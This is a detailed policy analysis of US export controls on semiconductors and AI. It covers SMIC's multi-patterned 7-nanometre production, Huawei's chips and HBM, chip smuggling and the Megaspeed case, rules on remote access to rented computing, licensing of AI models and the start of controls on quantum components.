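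### How SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without EUV

"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips and does not measure any part of them. What matters for lithography is the spacing of the lines. The finest spacing that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

half-pitch = k × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is about 0.28 in good factory conditions. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, which raises NA to 1.35. The half-pitch is then 40 nanometres, so the lines repeat every 80 nanometres. An EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, can print lines that repeat about every 23 nanometres.

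In TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the most closely spaced wires repeat every 40 nanometres and parts of the transistors every 30, too close to print in one DUV exposure. A foundry can make such closely spaced lines by printing and etching every second line, then printing the rest in the gaps. It can also coat the sides of each printed line and remove the line, which leaves two thinner lines in its place, or four if the process is repeated.

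TSMC used these methods for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and Nvidia's A100 was made with that process. SMIC followed by 2022 with a simple chip for mining bitcoin. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC had therefore reached this generation before most controls on DUV machines existed, using machines it could buy legally.

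Repeated patterning, however, raises the cost of each chip because it lowers yield and slows production. Each extra exposure has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and each one requires more coating, etching and cleaning. If every exposure spoils 1% of the dies, 67% survive 40 exposures but only 45% survive 80. Each mask layer also adds a day or more to production, so with twenty extra layers a foundry waits at least 20 more days to learn whether a change has worked. A machine that exposes each wafer twice as many times can process only half as many wafers.

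Each generation is harder to make because more layers need this treatment. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) describes an industry consensus that mass production at 5 nanometres or below requires EUV. A foundry can make such chips with DUV machines, but the consensus is that it cannot make them cheaply enough in large numbers.

### The machine controls of 2022 and 2023

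The October 2022 rule applied to factories in China that made any of three kinds of chip: processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. The restrictions on American workers had the fastest effect. Within days, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Toolmakers' engineers install the machines and keep them adjusted, so a factory without those engineers may struggle to use even the equipment it owns.

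ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Tokyo Electron could still sell many machines to China that their American competitors could not. The United States reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands began to require them on 1 September for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, starting with ASML's NXT:2000i.

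The Dutch rule left out two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which line up successive exposures less precisely than the newer models but well enough for 7-nanometre chips. In October 2023 BIS extended US controls to them by changing the content test that had failed to stop the EUV sale in 2019. For these machines, it lowered the threshold from 25% American content to zero if the buyer was an advanced Chinese factory, so a single American part brought the machine under US law. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing both models.

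Each of these steps gave Chinese factories months of warning. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders for less advanced factories after customers elsewhere asked for later delivery. That may account for much of the rise, but an immersion machine bought for simple chips can also help make advanced ones. The machines that arrived before the deadlines will work for years, which is one reason SMIC's output kept growing after the controls.

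Maintenance is another gap in the controls. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular adjustment, especially in factories that rely on repeated patterning, which requires precise alignment. A US rule barred American engineers from servicing advanced Chinese factories but did not apply to Dutch and Japanese engineers. In 2024, US officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict this work too.

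The Match Act, one of the bills in the defence package of December 2026, is meant to deal with such differences. Its sponsors want allied governments to adopt controls as strict as the American ones and, if they refuse, want Washington to apply its own rules to foreign machines. American toolmakers stand to gain, since they now lose sales to foreign competitors. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose revenue that helps pay for their next machines, and Chinese toolmakers would gain the customers. The case for the act is strongest for lithography and servicing, where Chinese companies are least able to replace imports.

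### The memory rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM. The rule requires a licence for stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An older HBM2E stack, with a bandwidth of 460 gigabytes a second and an area of about 110 square millimetres, has a density of about 4, so the rule covered every kind of HBM then in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to SK Hynix and Samsung.

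The same rule added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the control list and 140 organisations to the Entity List. It exempted Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from some of the new provisions because their governments had their own controls. BIS did not add CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker and the one most likely to produce HBM, to the Entity List.

Chinese companies had expected the memory controls, and some, including Huawei and Baidu, stockpiled Samsung's HBM during 2024. The requirement did not take effect until 31 December, which left four more weeks for deliveries. The stockpiles delayed the shortage, but by October 2026 Chinese chipmakers were looking for HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

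The control covers memory sold separately, not memory already mounted in an AI chip. As McGuire points out, the H200 contains HBM3E, a type that Chinese companies may not buy on its own. Each H200 that the United States licenses for export to China therefore includes six stacks of memory that a Chinese chipmaker could not have imported separately.

### The Ascend dies from TSMC

The 2020 rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but it made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Huawei did not order the dies under its own name. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

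Three million dies are enough for 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, several times what anyone thought Huawei would finish in 2025. These dies make it hard to estimate from Huawei's sales how much SMIC can produce. If Huawei finished 300,000 of these chips a year, it would have used 600,000 dies a year, and the dies from TSMC could have lasted five years. McGuire, who advocates strict controls, suggests that most or even all of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips may contain dies from TSMC rather than SMIC. The assumption that every Ascend chip sold in 2025 came from a Chinese factory has even less support.

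The case also exposed a weakness in how foundries checked their customers. A foundry knows how a die is built, but it may not know who will buy it or what the finished product will be. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries to presume that any processor of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better is a controlled AI chip unless there is proof otherwise.

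Under the 2025 version, a foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the chip's designer or the designer met the conditions for authorisation. Otherwise, the foundry or a trusted packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packaging company matters because a customer could order several small dies, each under the limit, and join them afterwards. An A100 has 54 billion transistors, while many phone processors have fewer than 30 billion, so the test separated most AI chips from most others. BIS planned to raise the limit in later years for chips without HBM.

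BIS tightened this on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. (The same rule restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres.) These changes make it harder to place another concealed order, but they cannot recover the dies Huawei already has.

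### What SMIC can make in late 2026

SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips in volume, but Chinese designers want more than it can supply. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC is China's only foundry in the 7-nanometre class and used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, regard this shortage as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than design quality.

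SMIC's record revenue is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of $3.19 billion and faster-than-expected growth in AI-related demand. But the AI-related products SMIC named were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Data centres need these, but a foundry can make them with much older equipment than an AI processor requires.

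Claims about 5-nanometre production depend on how the term is defined. SMIC calls its processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Its co-founder Xie Zhifeng maintains that Chinese processors now perform at 7- and 5-nanometre levels and that performance matters more than the label, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). But a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, suggests that the process is in the 7-nanometre class, with transistors packed more tightly than before but much worse energy efficiency than foreign competitors, according to Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026).

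Both descriptions can be true, because a designer can make an older process faster by using more silicon or more electricity. For AI chips, that means fewer chips per wafer and higher power bills. SemiAnalysis, which also examined N+3, expects SMIC to keep improving through repeated patterning and tighter design rules, with each step adding cost and risk. The evidence therefore supports volume production on an improved 7-nanometre process, but not yet on a 5-nanometre one.

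Huawei's newer AI chips will give a better measure of SMIC's capacity, because the old TSMC dies do not fit the new designs. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, cites reports that Huawei would produce about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. If that is right, SMIC has become a large supplier of AI processors, though he calls its production process highly inefficient. McGuire had noted that the two Ascend 950 models planned for 2026 had a lower TPP than the 910C, and thought this might mean SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Huawei has since moved the planned date for the more powerful Ascend 960DT three quarters earlier, to early 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*, but nobody outside Huawei has tested that chip.

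### Huawei's stacked chips

Huawei's main answer to the lack of EUV is a design called LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two stacked layers of silicon joined by tiny vertical connections. A signal can then travel a few micrometres up or down instead of hundreds of micrometres across the chip. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, reports in a paper that the average wire in typical cores became 20% shorter and some critical wires up to 70% shorter (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*). Shorter wires save power because moving data in a modern chip takes more energy than calculating with it.

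The design is already on sale in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei claims that the chip fits 55% more transistors into the same area without a new manufacturing process (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). It also claims 66% lower power use in the part that runs AI models. Some of that saving comes from adding silicon. According to He Tingbo's paper, Huawei gave this part four large cores in place of one large and two small ones so that it could do the same work at a lower voltage. Power varies with the square of voltage, so the reduction from 0.85 to 0.7 volts would by itself save about 32%. For the main processor cores, Huawei measured a saving of 41% in its own test but only 23% on Geekbench 6, a public benchmark.

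A teardown also suggests that Huawei has stacked less of the circuit than the name "LogicFolding" implies. The lower die is mostly cache memory and input/output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026).

LogicFolding increases the number of transistors in a given area of the finished chip, but not the number on each wafer. Two layers need two pieces of silicon, so the method does little to relieve SMIC's capacity shortage unless Huawei can make one layer in an older factory. The method also adds steps that can fail. Zhou lists aligning the two layers, warped wafers and yield among the problems Huawei still has to solve.

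Huawei's first AI chip with LogicFolding, the Ascend 990, is not due until around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Huawei's larger goal is to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, although it remains limited to roughly 7-nanometre manufacturing, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). Even if Huawei reaches that density, its transistors will be no smaller or more efficient than SMIC's process allows.

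### China's own HBM

CXMT began making HBM3E in small quantities in 2026, as The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. This was "risk production", in which a manufacturer makes chips before it has finished proving the process. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and might use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

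Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield in trial runs at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT would get 250 good stacks from every thousand, enough for 31 chips that need eight each. SK Hynix would get enough for 87. In one test, CXMT's memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of December 2026, because its customers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

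HBM is hard to make because every layer of a stack has to work. If a manufacturer adds each layer successfully 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks will work. CXMT has experience with ordinary memory, and had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But it struggles with stacking and lacks the advanced equipment that export controls keep it from buying. Samsung was selling HBM4 by that quarter, so CXMT was at least one generation behind.

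Huawei has tried to depend less on standard HBM by designing its own. In September 2025 it announced two kinds for its Ascend 950 chips. The simpler one gives each chip a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second, and the faster one gives 4,000, the same as Nvidia's H20. Huawei did not say who would make the memory, which still requires a factory that can stack DRAM reliably. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

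Wafers and memory both limit Chinese output in late 2026, but probably not for the same companies. Designers without a stock of dies have to compete for SMIC's capacity. Huawei has drawn first on its stock of TSMC dies and then on a large share of SMIC's production, so memory is more likely to limit its output. CXMT could ease the memory shortage in 2027 if its yield improves.

### Chinese lithography machines

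Chinese toolmakers have made much more progress in etching and deposition than in lithography. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that the toolmakers have begun to produce immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. Five machines could make a difference to one foundry if they were as fast and precise as ASML's, but no Chinese factory has yet shown that they are.

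Huawei is paying for much of this work and persuading factories to try the results. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei are both testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. The machine's projection lenses come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Yuliangsheng therefore cannot count on a regular supply, and a Chinese replacement for these lenses may be harder to build than the rest of the machine.

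EUV is much further away. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A Chinese prototype exists, but James reports that it has made no chips. Also in October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source, one of the main parts of an EUV machine. The company claimed that 90% of the components were Chinese and that the light source could reach the market in three to five years.

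The Chinese EUV light source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). An earlier ASML production machine needed about 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour. At the same dose of light, 15 watts would expose seven or eight wafers an hour. A complete machine also needs nearly perfect mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with nanometre precision, and it must run reliably for months.

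Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul thought China's announcements of progress might be meant partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine some years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

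## Smuggled chips, rented computing and controls beyond China's borders

A Chinese company that cannot get enough AI chips at home, from Nvidia or Huawei, may still be able to use chips abroad. The United States has spent three years trying to prevent this. Its rules now apply to data centres in Malaysia and Brazil, and in June 2026 it briefly extended them to everyone outside the United States who used two American AI models.

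### Why a control on shipments does not control use

An export licence covers the shipment of specific goods to a specific buyer in a specific place. Once the goods arrive, the government that licensed them has little direct knowledge of who uses them.

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia bought 2,000 of Nvidia's best chips in early 2026, when such a sale generally needed no US licence. The company might resell some chips to a buyer in China, which would be illegal because US rules also cover re-exports. It might turn out to have a Chinese parent company. Or it might keep all the chips in its data centre and rent access to them to a developer in Shenzhen.

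Since November 2023, BIS has required sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself operates. Before that, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy chips that the parent could not. The rule works only if the seller finds out who the ultimate parent is, which can be hard when ownership runs through several holding companies.

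Renting computing power remained lawful for much longer. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export required goods, software or technical knowledge to move. A renter sends in data and gets back results, while the chips stay where they are.

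A Chinese developer could train a model abroad on chips that it is not allowed to import, then download the finished model to China. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills one terabyte, which the developer could download in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers of chips or cloud services for training Chinese companies' models might need a licence if they knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to the compliance firm Kharon. Ordinary commercial rental was still allowed.

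### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Commerce Department expected Chinese factories to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, so smuggling would have been a major source of supply at the median estimate but a minor one at the low end. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as "reportedly widespread" and growing, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged transit points, but gives no figure.

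Sales figures based on billing can mislead about where chips go, because a company can buy them through an office in Singapore for servers in Texas. Nvidia billed 18% of its sales to Singapore in the financial year that ended in January 2025, which looked suspicious for a country of six million people. Chee (2026), in *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties*, reports that most of the chips billed there were for customers elsewhere. Nvidia put the share it shipped to Singapore at less than 2%.

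Prosecutions give firmer evidence, though only about smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or 4% of CNAS's median estimate for 2024. Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. These cases show that chips were smuggled on a commercial scale, but not whether the total was closer to 10,000 or 200,000 a year.

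### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of Nvidia's leadership crisis in November 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell chip smuggling from renting out computing power. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

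The US and Singaporean governments have confirmed the main steps of their investigations of Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Huang left the company that August.

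Singapore's police investigated possible false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating six other people and Megaspeed.

The most serious claims are still allegations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. No court or government has publicly established that any did. Two sources told Reuters that the evidence so far suggested Huang had been an intelligence asset, someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the espionage claims, and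 Beijing rejects them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but said on 12 November that it was examining its own chip export practices (*Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had occurred. Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive hours before the listing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

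The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted too late. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the listing to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Even if Megaspeed never sent a chip to China, it could have rented many chips to Chinese developers, who could train a model about as well on chips in Malaysia as on chips in Shenzhen. Unless the company had a Chinese parent, this renting was probably lawful until 19 November 2026. The investigations are mainly about where the chips went and who controlled the company.

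### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to deal with both smuggling and renting by limiting how many chips most countries could have. In its last week in office, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that varied by country.

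| Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Most other countries, including India, Singapore and Malaysia | A national limit of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau | No access to the new exceptions |

The limits for the middle group had exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the national total, and approved data-centre companies could build beyond it. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a single authorisation covering many countries, but they could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one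 country in the middle group.

The rule also included the first US export control on model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. The control applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Anyone can download open weights, so requiring a licence to export them would not limit access.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

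The announcement did not repeal the rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. In January 2025 BIS had moved some of its older licence requirements into the new worldwide framework, so when it stopped enforcing that framework, exporters could not be sure whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. On 31 May 2026, more than a year later, BIS confirmed that they did, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. In the meantime, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors to decide whether the announcement was itself legally a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

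BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so US law still covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a buyer in Brazil.

### Companies half-owned by listed firms

The Entity List has a similar weakness, because it applies to organisations by name. BIS had to list well over a hundred Huawei affiliates in 2019 and 2020, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than officials can list it.

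In September 2025 BIS published a rule to fix this. The same licence requirements would apply to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, even if BIS had never named it. The listed companies' stakes would count together, so two listed firms with 30% and 25% of a trading company would bring it under the rule.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended some of its own controls on minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. While the rule is suspended, an unlisted subsidiary can still buy many goods that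 its listed parent cannot.

The suspension of the half-ownership rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods. A Chinese company's subsidiary already needs a licence for advanced chips because of where its parent is based, even if neither company is on the list. The rule would add the most restrictions on goods whose licensing doesn't depend on the parent's location, such as ordinary factory equipment and spare parts.

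### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled commercial renting of computing in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it published and brought into force on 19 November. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as an executive order now requires. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

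The licence requirement still applies to the chips, not the rental service. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre crosses that threshold later, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it played no part in the original sale.

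To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by the TPP of each model:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 |

A Chinese developer can still run small but useful projects below this threshold. With 758 H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it could train a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 23 days. But training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled its weights, would take more than ten years on the same chips. The threshold therefore makes it very hard to train a leading model on rented chips without a licence.

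BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H200s at each of two linked sites, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by dividing a large cluster between several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

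Data centres that already supplied this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This warning gives BIS much of its leverage over foreign operators, which will want Nvidia's next generation of chips. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it does not consider them an equal threat.

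BIS will consider applications for Chinese companies to rent B300s in another country case by case. That makes renting easier than buying, at least on paper, because BIS presumes that it will refuse to let a Chinese company import the chips.

The second part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can expand without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

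The rule depends heavily on what sellers and operators know. A data centre has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, and some customers will have reason to hide this. The rule may also face legal challenges. Wiley concludes that it narrows the position BIS took in 2009 without fully reversing it, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals contestable. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access.

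### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify where their advanced chips are. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips, but that is slow. A chip could instead report its location by responding to a signal from a trusted server whose position is known.

A chip's response time limits how far it can be from the server, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in southern Malaysia should be able to respond in one or two milliseconds. A single slow response is weak evidence because networks add delays,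 but a chip that never responds to a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds is probably not in southern Malaysia.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to check where its chips are, which customers could choose to install. A legal requirement would be more useful, because smugglers would not install the software voluntarily. But location checks would help only against smuggling. They would not stop a Malaysian data centre from renting its chips to a Chinese developer, because the chips would still be in Malaysia.

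### From components to finished models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including allies and foreign nationals living in the United States. The apparent reason was the models' skill at hacking. The paper also reports that Anthropic had said an early version of its best model could find serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers without human help.

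Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Commerce later authorised release to certain trusted partners, according to the title of a legal briefing that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. In November 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in the same line to the public, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

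The directive went further than the AI Diffusion Rule would have. The 2025 rule controlled model weights, which a foreign buyer would have had to receive as a file. Anthropic's users typed requests and read the answers without ever receiving the weights. Wiley notes that BIS had long held that using software on an American server in this way was not an export.

It was also much less selective than the chip controls. Chip sellers have a few thousand buyers at most, and weeks to check each one. An AI company serves millions of people within seconds, often without knowing their nationality, so a licence requirement for "any foreign person" is close to a ban unless the company has already built a way to check identities.

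### Whether wider controls push countries towards China

Supporters of wider controls argue that limiting shipments achieves little if a Chinese company can rent the same chips abroad. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The argument is strong if the aim is to limit Chinese developers' access to compute. With licensing, the US government would also learn who rents large clusters, which it often does not know now.

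There is a case for allowing some renting, however. An American supplier or a friendly government can cut off access to a rented chip the day a crisis starts, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia's chips also keep writing software for them rather than for Huawei's.

Chatham House argues that Washington's frequent policy changes give other countries reason not to depend on an AI system they do not control, and it sees the growth of national AI programmes as a result. It would prefer that Washington agree with allies on several layers of control, including checks on who uses cloud services. The November rule added such checks seven months later, but Washington imposed them alone. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that after June 2026, losing access to American AI models was no longer just a theoretical risk for allies, because it had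 happened to them.

These countries cannot yet easily replace Nvidia with Chinese chips. Huawei and its Chinese rivals cannot meet demand at home, so they have few chips to export. BIS has also tried to deter foreign buyers, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export controls, with penalties that could include prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

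Chinese models are a more immediate alternative, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on chips they already have. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers had it try to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off, averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. A government that wanted the best model for defending its networks would still have chosen an American one, but the United States could not switch off a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

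## Controls on quantum computing components

The United States began to control quantum computers and their main parts in September 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer that did commercially important work. BIS therefore had to judge which future machines would matter and which parts Chinese laboratories would find hardest to replace. With AI chips, it could start from Nvidia's A100, which developers were already buying by the thousand.

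### What a quantum computer needs

An ordinary computer stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, and a quantum computer can use this to solve certain problems in far fewer steps. Engineers make qubits from single ions, particles of light or small superconducting circuits, among other things.

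Heat, vibration and stray radio waves disturb a qubit. Superconducting qubits, which Google and the leading Chinese group use, typically work at 20 millikelvin (a fiftieth of a degree above absolute zero) or below. A pulse tube cooler first brings the equipment down to about 4 kelvin (−269°C). A dilution refrigerator then cools it to the working temperature by mixing two isotopes of helium, which absorbs heat.

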